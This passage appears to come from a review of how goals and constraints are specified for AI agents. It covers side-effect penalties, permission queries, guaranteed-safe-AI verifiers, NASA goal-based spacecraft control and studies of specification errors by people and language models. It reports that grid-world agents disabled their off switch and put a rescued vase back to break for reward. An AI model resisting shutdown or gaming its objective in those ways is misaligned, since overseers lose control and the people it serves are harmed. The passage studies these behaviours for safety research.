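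Suppose the rug, door, box and cat in the house each have two possible conditions, which gives 16 states. Once the robot dirties a rug that it cannot clean, it can no longer reach the 8 states with a clean rug, so the penalty is 8/16 = 0.5. Losing the cat also makes 8 states unreachable, so it has the same penalty. Moving the box has no penalty, because the robot can move it back. If each minute adds one point, the total is 2 + 0.5β for the rug, 5 + 0.5β for the living room and 6 for the study. When β is above 8, the study has the lowest total, so the robot goes that way.

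The measure therefore protects the rug even though no one mentioned it. But it treats losing the cat as no worse than dirtying the rug, and it lets the robot move a box that might hold something fragile. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states people value, with the weights possibly learned from human feedback. That would help protect the cat, but someone would again have to tell the agent what matters.

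The choice of baseline also affects what the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small grid worlds:

- The *starting state*. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry diner. Agents with a relative-reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible change from the start.
- *Inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. With some versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken without it.
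- *Stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent pays for each change only once, and it left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe.

Stepwise inaction fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road that will crash if the agent does nothing. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

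David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* raises a version of the sushi problem for very powerful AI systems. A penalty for letting the world diverge from its expected course gives the system a reason to take control of unrelated things to keep them on that course. Dalrymple proposes a world model that is deliberately agnostic about what people will do. If the system cannot predict people, the best way to limit the worst-case divergence is to leave them alone. A commenter asked how anyone would define divergence, given that almost any useful action has knock-on effects.

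### Preserving the ability to do other things

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It gives the agent a set of auxiliary tasks and penalises it for changing how well it could do them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total score the agent could expect on auxiliary task i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises R − λ × Penalty/Scale, where R is the reward for the real task and λ sets how heavily changes are penalised. Penalty is the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary tasks, and Scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅). For example, suppose the agent could score 10 and 6 on two auxiliary tasks after doing nothing, but 4 and 8 after some action. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.34 points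 for taking that action.

The auxiliary tasks can be unrelated to anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that the ability to do one task is linked to the ability to do many others, so breaking a factory's equipment, for example, interferes with every task that uses it.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests agents in five grid worlds, each with one thing to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) passed all five tests, the one using relative reachability with an inaction baseline passed three, and the one with no penalty passed two.

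The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off keeps its options open, so a measure that counts only lost options does not penalise it. AUP compares the agent's prospects with those it would have after shutdown, and counts the large gain as an impact. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

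The successful AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its grid. A version without a model disabled the off switch because it compared outcomes only one step ahead, before the shutdown would have happened. The penalty's weight, λ, also needs careful tuning. In these grids, reaching the goal ends the run and reduces every auxiliary score to zero. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so the agent earns 1 − λ and never finishes its task if λ is above 1.

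Both papers tested their methods only in tiny worlds, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary scores with ratings from several overseers and adjusts λ after each observed outcome to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target.

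### Asking which things may change

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that divides the features of its world into *free* ones that it may change, *locked* ones that it must not change, and *unknown* ones that it can ask the person about. It treats unknown features as locked until the person says otherwise, so a poorly chosen question can waste time but cannot make the agent's plan unsafe.

The agent first works out which questions could matter. An unknown feature is *relevant* only if the best plan would change that feature under some combination of answers. In the house, the rug, the living-room door and the box are relevant. The robot does not need to ask about the bookshelf, since no useful route disturbs it.

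Suppose the robot may interrupt the person only once, to ask about two features. It compares each question with the best alternative question in the worst case, and chooses the one with the smallest possible *regret*:

| The robot asks about | Worst case | Time lost compared with the best question |
|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | Only the box is free | 12 − 6 = 6 minutes |
| Rug and box | Only the door is free | 12 − 5 = 7 minutes |
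| Door and box | Only the rug is free | 12 − 2 = 10 minutes |

The robot should therefore ask about the rug and the door. Zhang and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finds a question with the smallest worst-case regret. They ran 1,500 simulated trials in which a robot had to cross an office with ten randomly placed carpets. The algorithm's questions were as good as those found by exhaustive search, and it was much faster on longer questions. A simpler, greedy method, which built each question in steps without revisiting earlier choices, did nearly as well on short questions but worse on longer ones.

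Permissions can also depend on time. A *revertible* feature may change as long as it returns to its original value by the end. For example, a person could allow a robot to open a door if it closes the door afterwards, which is a constraint on the final state. But a cat could leave while the door is open. To prevent that, the person would need a maintenance goal that the cat stays inside or a rule that the door stays shut throughout.

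The 2018 method needs a safe route to fall back on, such as the one around the outside. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this requirement. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

Suppose the garden gate is locked and both remaining routes cross the rug. One also needs the door open, and the other needs the box moved. The robot estimates a 50% chance that the rug is free and a 60% chance that each of the others is. Asking about the door first, because that answer is more likely to be yes, takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the rug first takes only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes.

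To find such questions, the robot looks for sets of features that block every route if all are locked, but leave a route open if any one is free. Here the sets are the rug alone, and the door and box together. They resemble the minimal conflicts in a goal network, except that the robot cannot relax a constraint without the person's permission. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, this approach asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds per question to calculate with 14 carpets.

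Asking still relies on the person to foresee consequences. Someone who has forgotten about the cat may say the door can stay open. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot has a list of features the person understands, and that permission to change one feature does not depend on another. Neither method can produce a question about something missing from that list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it because its model has no information about this effect. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback or changing the environment, which in this house could mean rolling up the rug.

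### Who supplies the world model

Freezing, penalties and questions all depend on a world model that includes the things at risk. At JPL, engineers wrote the model by hand. A capable agent might already contain one, according to a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

They consider agents that pursue goals written in temporal logic, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem shows that someone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most:

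√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals for the agent, such as making an outcome occur either at most 50 times in 100 attempts or more than 50 times. The option the agent pursues indicates whether the outcome's probability is above or below about a half, and other thresholds narrow the estimate.

If δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for an outcome with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. The agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned that it knocks over a vase once every thousand trips.

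The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change and that the agent observes everything. Every state must be reachable from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover irreversible side effects, such as broken vases and cats that never come back, which are the ones people most want to prevent. The conclusion also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without having learned any of the environment's probabilities.

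Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They hope that people could extract such models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans, but they leave developing methods that work at scale to future research. The theorem also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

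### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs in which a *verifier* checks a powerful AI system's output against a *safety specification* before the output can affect the world. The verifier uses a world model to work out the output's consequences. This resembles checking a goal network before it runs, but the aim is a mathematical guarantee for systems much more capable than a spacecraft planner.

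The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that using such models to prove a biological design harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He notes that scientists do not know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model can be accurate without being exact. It needs to be a *sound over-approximation*, one that allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that constrains a temperature only to stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee if the constraint really holds, even though the model does not predict the temperature. Ammann also suggests monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted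 backup if observations contradict the model.

In the house, an over-approximation could allow the cat to go anywhere it can reach through open doors. The verifier would then reject the living-room route, even though the cat might well have stayed asleep. This result is useful and doesn't require predicting what the cat will do. But if the model also allowed the cat to open doors, knock over the vase and trip the robot, the verifier might reject every route. The approach works only if the model covers everything that could actually happen while ruling out enough for some useful plans to pass.

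Critics doubt that such approximations are feasible for the most important risks. Responding to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that they are feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argued that some applications can avoid the hardest modelling. A DNA synthesis machine could produce only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, so the verifier would only have to check each sequence against the list, not predict what a new one does to the human body. This applies the freezing default again, with exceptions approved one at a time. It suits a machine with a narrow function better than an agent that people want to use for unforeseen tasks. In discussing his own plan, Dalrymple agreed that building a framework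 for such world models is the hard part and said researchers should work on it first.

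## What spacecraft and other working systems have shown

A spacecraft has few enough parts for engineers to model it by hand, so much of the practical experience with declared goals comes from space missions. Some of the systems built for these missions never flew.

| System | What people specified | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent (1999) | Goals for navigation and engine use | In space, for 35 hours |
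| Earth Observing-1 science agent (from 2003) | Observations, and features to look for | In space, in routine use |
| Mission Data System on the Rocky 7 rover (2004) | Three goals for a short drive | On Earth |
| A Mars rover's day rewritten as goals (2006) | One day's work | On paper |
| Antenna array (2008) | Reception of a signal | On prototype hardware |
| Energy management for a crewed vehicle (2011) | Use of stored energy | On Earth |
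| Perseverance's onboard planner | Activities with priorities and time windows | On Mars |

### Remote Agent's two goals

In May 1999, NASA let AI software called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the two goals the software received: spend an hour every day determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

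Remote Agent consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plan, and a diagnosis program that inferred the state of the hardware. Determining the orbit required photographs of certain asteroids. The planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to photograph and added turns to point the camera at them. The executive worked with goals that specified states. For example, if a device had to stay on between two times and went off, the executive switched it on again.

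*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the project needed about 12 hours of thrust to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. Taken literally, "at most 12 hours" allows the engine never to start, but the planner scheduled the thrust anyway. It built its plans from models that engineers had written and had never learned by trial and error to collect a reward, so it had no incentive to exploit the wording. The other spacecraft planners in this section also had no such incentive, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about agents trained to maximise a score.

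### What went wrong in flight

The run began on Monday, May 17. While making its first plan, the planner backtracked far more than it had in a rehearsal on the ground, which worried the team. The cause was harmless. The probe's list of asteroids differed from the test computer's, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Later, the team simulated a camera that would not switch off, and the planner made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use.

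Early on Tuesday, Remote Agent failed to turn the engine off. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a fault called a deadlock. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports that the bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* recounts that the operators first sent commands to learn more about the problem. They stopped the experiment late that afternoon, and the engine turned off.

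The plan included the end of the thrust, but the program that had to carry it out had stopped working. An end time limits an agent only if something enforces it. The probe's ordinary flight software could disable Remote Agent with a single command, but it did not do so because the probe was otherwise healthy. A separate timer on the engine would have caught the fault.

According to the engineers' accounts, data sent to Earth showed that Remote Agent was still running but had stopped executing its plan. The team then traced the fault to missing code that should have kept the two parts of the executive from interfering with each other. JPL credits Remote Agent with providing all the clues to its own bug, but the engineers describe a larger role for people.

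The team designed a six-hour replacement scenario and tested it overnight in about ten hours. They also wrote a fix for the bug, but the project's managers chose to fly without it because they considered it insufficiently tested and thought the deadlock unlikely to recur in six hours. Pandu Nayak, a deputy manager of Remote Agent's development, said that people on the ground would have needed days to produce a new plan themselves. This time saving is one of the clearest practical benefits reported from the flight, though it rests on an estimate.

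On Friday, the team simulated three more faults. Remote Agent restarted a failed electronics unit, traced another fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck closed. A real fault also occurred when a message about the engine's state never reached Remote Agent. Its estimate then no longer matched the engine's true state, so it stopped the engine's start-up sequence. The mismatch did no harm, and Remote Agent finished the rest of the scenario. Bernard and colleagues note that repeating such messages at intervals would have avoided the problem.

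The team reported that the experiment met 100% of its objectives, which were to demonstrate abilities such as making a new plan after a failure or rejecting an unachievable low-priority goal. The experiment could therefore meet every objective even though an engine ran past its planned stop, and the 100% is not the share of goals that Remote Agent achieved.

### What the ground tests missed

Remote Agent's testers originally prepared for a six-day run. Two months before the flight, the project asked them to leave the camera on because of temperature concerns and to cut thrusting from about four days to 12 hours. They compressed the scenario into two days, which removed the spare time between activities. The planner had to backtrack more, and in some tests it ran out of time before finding a plan.

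Some of the earlier tests had also used unrealistic values, with every turn taking at most 20 minutes when some actually took over an hour. The testers had covered every pair of values for the scenario's settings, but one failure depended on three settings: how long the engine took to start, how soon the next navigation session began, and how long the probe took to turn. Pairwise testing can miss such a failure, just as checking goals in pairs can miss a conflict among three.

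The planner might have to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days, which was too many to test. The testers identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 start times at, near and between them. From the results, Nayak and colleagues concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 860 of the 172,800 seconds. They prepared a backup procedure in case it did.

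### A satellite that sets its own observation goals

The science agent on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite, began as an experiment in 2003 and later went into routine use. Ingham shows how it used the satellite's images to set new goals. After the satellite took an image, the software checked it for clouds and, if the view was clear enough, searched for features that interested scientists. When it found one, it could set a new observation goal, and the onboard planner revised the schedule to include it.

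A scientist using this system specifies what kind of event deserves another look instead of requesting each observation, and the detector determines when one has occurred. If the detector misclassifies a cloud's edge as an eruption, the planner can meet the resulting goal and still waste the observation. Checking the goals for conflicts would not reveal the error, because the goals would be compatible.

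Ingham credits the agent with lowering operating costs and increasing the scientific return. Some of that benefit probably comes from analysing images on board. An engineer could have the same detector trigger a prewritten list of commands to photograph the site again, so the satellite's record does not show how much of the benefit came from declaring goals.

### The Mission Data System on the ground

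Barrett and colleagues tested JPL's Mission Data System on Rocky 7, a research rover, and in simulation. In the simplest test, the rover waited five seconds, turned 90 degrees, drove forward three metres and parked. The request had three main goals and five timepoints. Elaboration turned the request into constraints on 54 interacting state variables.

This ratio shows how much work elaboration saves the operator and how much modelling a short drive requires. Engineers had to describe the 54 variables and their interactions before anyone could use the three goals. They could reuse that model for other drives, so the effort makes more sense for a rover that will drive for years than for a single test.

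In the simulation, no planning component took more than a third of a second at a time. The simulation ran on a desktop workstation at about 3 gigahertz, much faster than a typical spacecraft processor. Measurements of memory and processor use on the rovers were only beginning in 2004.

JPL later demonstrated goal-based control on prototype hardware for an array of antennas that would communicate with distant spacecraft. In Ingham's example, the operator wants an antenna to be receiving the target's signal. According to the model, this requires the target to be transmitting and the antenna to be online and pointing at it. Elaboration therefore adds a goal that the antenna is healthy, tracking and on target.

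The example also includes a *knowledge goal*, which requires the state of the received signal to be known. It constrains the software's estimate of the world rather than the world itself. A similar goal might have exposed Remote Agent's mistaken estimate of its engine, if the estimator became less certain when an expected message did not arrive.

A 2006 study listed among JPL's publications came closest to comparing the two styles directly. Morris, Ingham and colleagues described the tools and flight rules that operators used to plan a real day of work for one of the Mars Exploration Rovers, the pair that landed in 2004. They then specified a goal network for the same objectives. They reported several additional benefits from the goal version, but the study covered only how to specify the day's work, and no rover on Mars executed the goal network.

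A fair comparison of goal-based control and a careful command list would run both against the same faults, with equally experienced engineers, and count the failures and the hours of work. None of the projects described here did that. Their records show that goal-based control can work, but not that it causes fewer failures.

JPL also applied goal-based control to energy use in the Space Exploration Vehicle, a proposed vehicle for astronauts. The problem is much like battery forecasting for the lunar rover, described earlier. The vehicle never flew, so nobody has tested whether a crew on a real mission would get battery warnings early enough or would trust them.

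### The rover that was meant to use it

In 2004, Barrett and colleagues expected the Mission Data System to control the Mars Science Laboratory rover, later named Curiosity, when it reached Mars in 2010. The rover arrived in 2012 and took its instructions as command sequences. A NASA web page from before the launch, *Technologies of Broad Benefit*, described how engineers would send the rover a sequence of instructions each day, after testing it on a similar rover on Earth.

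The reason for the change is less clear. Cook (2013), the mission's deputy project manager, writes in *Mars Science Lab* that the project inherited several key parts of its architecture from the earlier Mars rovers. He also says early design choices tend to give more weight to costs that are easy to estimate, such as the number of electronics boxes, than to costs that appear late, such as the difficulty of testing. A preference for proven designs could also explain why the rover kept command sequences, but this is a guess, because Cook is discussing electronics and does not mention the Mission Data System.

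JPL kept developing the system. NASA Tech Briefs' *Mission Data System Java Edition Version 7* (2013) describes a later edition for building goal-based control systems. In its overview, JPL recommends the approach for many fields beyond space but does not name a mission that flew it.

### Why operators hesitated

Predictability was the main concern about Remote Agent. Bernard and colleagues report that the planner made mission operators more uncomfortable than any other part of Remote Agent. Operators could not always tell when it would act. To help them, the team generated a list of predicted events before the flight and ran an identical planner on the ground. Even so, when the first plan took an unfamiliar path, the developers felt the same discomfort as their critics.

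They answered that people can build confidence in the whole system by testing each component's behaviour. This works for the asteroid photographs, since the planner had solved each type of photography problem before, though not that particular combination. It is less convincing for the two real faults in flight, which both arose where components exchanged information. The deadlock was between two parts of the executive, and the message was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent.

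The models were hard to get right. Remote Agent cost $8 million from 1995 to 1999, including an early demonstration. Over two years, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner. Of those 233, about 45% concerned the planner's model of the spacecraft, while fewer than 10% concerned the general-purpose search program. That program could be reused on another mission, but the model would have to be rewritten.

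Bernard and colleagues say that the models needed little tuning as engineers learned more about the hardware, but that even small changes late in the project required laborious analysis because different parts of a model could depend on conflicting assumptions. Sometimes the team left a known flaw in the model and added a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation where the flaw mattered.

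Writing the goals was difficult too. Only one or two people on the team could do it, and Bernard and colleagues call it a "black art". This weakens the claim that goals let operators simply state what they want. The team recommended automatic checks for inconsistent goals and familiar tools such as graphical timelines.

Ingham identifies another problem with keeping several descriptions of the same spacecraft. Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnosis program each used their own, and these could become inconsistent. The Remote Agent team had also divided the work by program, so anyone who wanted to know how the software controlled the camera had to ask three people. For later missions, the team suggested making one group responsible for all the models of each subsystem.

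A project manager also has little reason to be the first to fly a new method, since the mission bears the risk and later missions get much of the benefit. Ingham suggests trying new software on technology-testing missions, or on spacecraft that have finished their main work, and gradually moving abilities from the ground to the spacecraft. For human missions, *A Customer View of Goal-Based Operations for Human Space Exploration* recommends starting with limited uses and moving to more ambitious ones as confidence grows.

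### Perseverance and PlanDev

Mars rover operations have gradually moved from commands toward constraints. For the rovers that landed in 2004, operators on Earth used a program called MAPGEN to schedule activities and check resources, but they still sent the rovers commands. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, carries a planner on board. Operators choose the activities and give each one a priority and a permitted time window. The planner then decides when to run them, based on the time and energy the rover actually has.

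Perseverance's planner also schedules the heating that an activity needs and the periods when the rover's main computer must be awake, much as elaboration added a heater goal to the transmitter request. But operators mostly request activities, such as an observation, rather than conditions in the world. This leaves the planner less freedom than state goals would, because it can change when an observation happens but cannot substitute a different way to learn the same thing. It also gives operators a familiar list of activities to review.

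PlanDev (formerly Aerie), NASA's open-source ground planning software, uses "scheduling goals" to determine which activities to place in a plan. One kind repeats an activity at a set interval, another adds an activity whenever a given condition holds, and a third sets how many times an activity must occur or its total duration. These are closer to action constraints than to state goals. A goal to run a heater every six hours is met once those runs are in the plan, even if the instrument would still be too cold. To catch that, a planner has to add a separate constraint on the temperature.

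### Declared states in cloud computing

Declared goals are much more common in cloud computing than in spaceflight. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running software on groups of computers, lets an engineer declare that, say, three copies of a web server should be running. A program called a controller repeatedly compares the actual number with the declared number, then starts or stops copies to make them match. If a computer running one of the copies fails, the controller starts another copy on a different computer. The declaration is a maintenance goal with no end time, and the controller maintains it reactively.

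Conflicts arise when two sources set the same number. An *autoscaler* changes the number of copies to suit demand. Suppose an engineer's configuration file specifies three copies, and the autoscaler has raised the number to ten during a busy period. The engineer then changes an unrelated setting and resubmits the whole file. Kubernetes cuts the number back to three, and the site may slow down or fail until the autoscaler raises it again. To avoid this, the Kubernetes documentation advises engineers to leave the number out of the file when an autoscaler controls it.

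Each instruction was reasonable, and the software carried both out correctly, but the later value replaced the earlier one. In the Mission Data System, requests for exactly three copies and exactly ten would fail to merge, so the planner would detect the conflict before stopping any servers. If the engineer had asked for *at least* three, the two requests would have been compatible.

Kubernetes later added server-side apply to detect such clashes. It records which person or program manages each setting and reports a conflict when another tries to change the value. It protects only those who use it, and an engineer can still force the change. Because it doesn't record what each party needs, it cannot detect that ten copies would satisfy someone who needs at least three.

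## Studies of how well people and language models write constraints

A planner can prove that a set of goals is consistent, but it cannot check whether the goals match what the person meant. People usually make requests in ordinary sentences, and one sentence can have several exact translations that permit different behaviour.

### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose someone tells an agent to "keep the site up while you migrate the database". Three statements about the world are enough to write this in temporal logic: *up* (the site is working), *migrating* (the migration is running) and *migrated* (the database is in its new place). Two reasonable translations are:

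- up U migrated. The migration finishes at some point, and the site is up in every snapshot before that.
- □(migrating → up). In every snapshot in which the migration is running, the site is up.

| What the agent does | up U migrated | □(migrating → up) |
|---|---|---|
| Migrates with the site up throughout | Accepts | Accepts |
| Never migrates, and leaves the site up | Rejects | Accepts |
| Takes the site down to prepare, then brings it up for the migration | Rejects | Accepts |
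| Finishes, finds a fault and repeats the migration with the site down | Accepts | Rejects |
| Finishes, then shuts the site down for good | Accepts | Accepts |

Neither formula is stricter in every case, and an agent can satisfy the second by doing nothing. Both accept the last row because neither restricts what happens after the migration.

A goal network could come closer by requiring the site to be up from the moment of the request until a day after the migration finishes, and the migration to finish by Sunday. This rejects every row but the first, as long as any later shutdown falls within that day. But if switching to the new database takes the site offline for ten seconds, the network is infeasible, even though most people would accept that. The person still has to decide what "up" means, such as whether a "back soon" page counts.

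### How well people read and write formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand temporal logic. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In the first round of the study, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for each other and answered them. The researchers picked the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings and gave versions of them to three more groups, all of whom had studied or used the logic before.

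| Group | Errors when putting formulas into English | Errors when putting English into formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

These error rates are probably higher than for typical requests, because the researchers chose questions that people had already gotten wrong. Still, every group made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, and anyone who specifies a goal has to write a formula.

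The most common writing error was misusing "always", usually by leaving it out, which occurred in about 16% of the answers. In the site example, leaving it out produces the formula migrating → up, which restricts only the first snapshot. If the migration has not started by then, the formula is already true, and the agent can take the site down during the migration without violating it.

Many people also misread "until". Nine of the 11 students in the last group read it in its weak sense, which doesn't require the second condition to ever come true. Someone who reads it this way would think "up U migrated" lets the agent skip the migration.

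Other mismatches came from ambiguous English wording. "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on now or later, or that it changes from off to on. In the 2021 student group, 18 answers fitted a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended.

### Whether people can tell what a specification permits

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to predict what robots would do under a given specification. Thirteen were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic of the plans the blue team could follow. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, at least one could lose, or no plan could meet it.

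On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, compared with 33% for random guessing. They did well when the specification guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right when it allowed a loss. They therefore tended to miss the kind of gap that allows specification gaming. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This matters for projects that rely on an expert to approve a specification.

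Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as easy for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but its authors. The GSAW working group claimed that goals are more readable than command sequences, also without testing this on anyone outside the group.

A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. In a similar game, 55 adults answered "valid" or "invalid", so random guessing would score 50%. Some had to draw three winning routes that met the specification before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". Some of this group also had software that rejected any route that broke the specification.

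| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing took much longer, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. Even correct routes didn't always help, because three winning routes cannot show that every permitted route wins. One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would let it.

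Both studies used formulas or direct renderings of them. Neither tested timelines like those in the Mission Data System, which may be easier to understand because they show each variable's name and each goal's start and end.

### Output that parses, output that can be solved and output that is right

Language models can write the formal version instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), gives a widely quoted estimate that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. The review gives most of its main claims its lowest certainty rating.

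*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for translating English into the planning language PDDL. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8% on it without special training, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. These scores are for two different models from 2024, so the gap between them is not a range of uncertainty.

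Planetarium applies three tests in turn. Suppose the request is to put two balls in room 1:

| Test | What passing it shows | A goal that fails it | GPT-4o's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseable | Software can read the file | One with a missing bracket | 96.1% |
| Solvable | Some plan reaches the stated goal | Ball 1 is in both rooms at once | 94.4% |
| Correct | The file describes the problem in the request | Only ball 1 is in room 1 | 24.8% |

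The goal in the last row is the most dangerous because a planner will find a plan for it and a checker will confirm that the plan works, even though the second ball may stay where it was.

Testing for correctness is harder than comparing text, because two files can list different facts and still describe the same problem. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and the relations between them. They then add any facts the file leaves out that must be true in every state that meets the goal, and check whether the two graphs match. If the request is for "a tower of three blocks", the check accepts any three blocks.

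The 24.8% figure reflects more than misunderstanding, because a large share of the errors came from models that ignored the supplied description of the domain, often by adding object types it did not use. Scores rose considerably when the researchers disregarded those types. The benchmark covers only final-state goals in three simple domains, such as stacking blocks, so it does not test whether a model can express a maintenance goal or a deadline.

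### What newer tests show

Newer models do much better on some tests. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) compared six models. GPT 5.2 scored highest on the first attempt, at 83%. With five attempts, four of the models produced at least one correct formula for 93% of requirements. But someone still has to pick the correct one, and the paper notes that this person would probably need to know some temporal logic.

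In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o scored 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%, even after seeing five worked examples. The paper's proposed system reached 27.8%. These requirements had nested conditions, and the models had to infer from context what each term referred to. The two papers used different requirements and different generations of models, so the gap between 83% and 15% does not show how much the models improved.

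*GinSign* (2025) distinguishes getting the logical structure right, such as □(a → b), from grounding, which means connecting *a* and *b* to the right variables in the system. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the structure right every time in three test domains. When the test also required correct grounding, its score fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue, and 38.8% for a warehouse. In the site example, a model could write □(migrating → up) correctly but connect "up" to a signal that shows only that the server is switched on, so the formula could stay true while the site failed for every customer.

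Some recent work on PDDL mainly measures whether a planner can use a model's output, rather than whether the output has the intended meaning. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) mainly reports how often a planner can solve the output, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark based on whether a planner can verify that the output is executable. High scores on these measures are comparable to GPT-4o's 94.4% for solvable output, not its 24.8% for output with the correct meaning.

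Tests of whether generated PDDL has the right meaning take work to build for each domain. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) uses Planetarium's equivalence check for the three domains that have one, and compares only the structure of the files in three others. *PDDLCoder* (2026) instead tests whether the resulting plan can be applied to the task. This can expose errors in the model's description of actions that a planner relying only on that description would miss.

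Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* that leading models can also translate English rules about an agent's actions into specifications for Agent-C, the paper's enforcement system.

### Stricter formats

One remedy is to restrict what a model can write. A grammar can rule out a formula with a missing bracket, but it can't detect that a valid formula lacks a necessary "always". *LTLGuard* (2026) combined grammar checks with relevant examples. For Mistral-7B, a small model, this raised the share of valid formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

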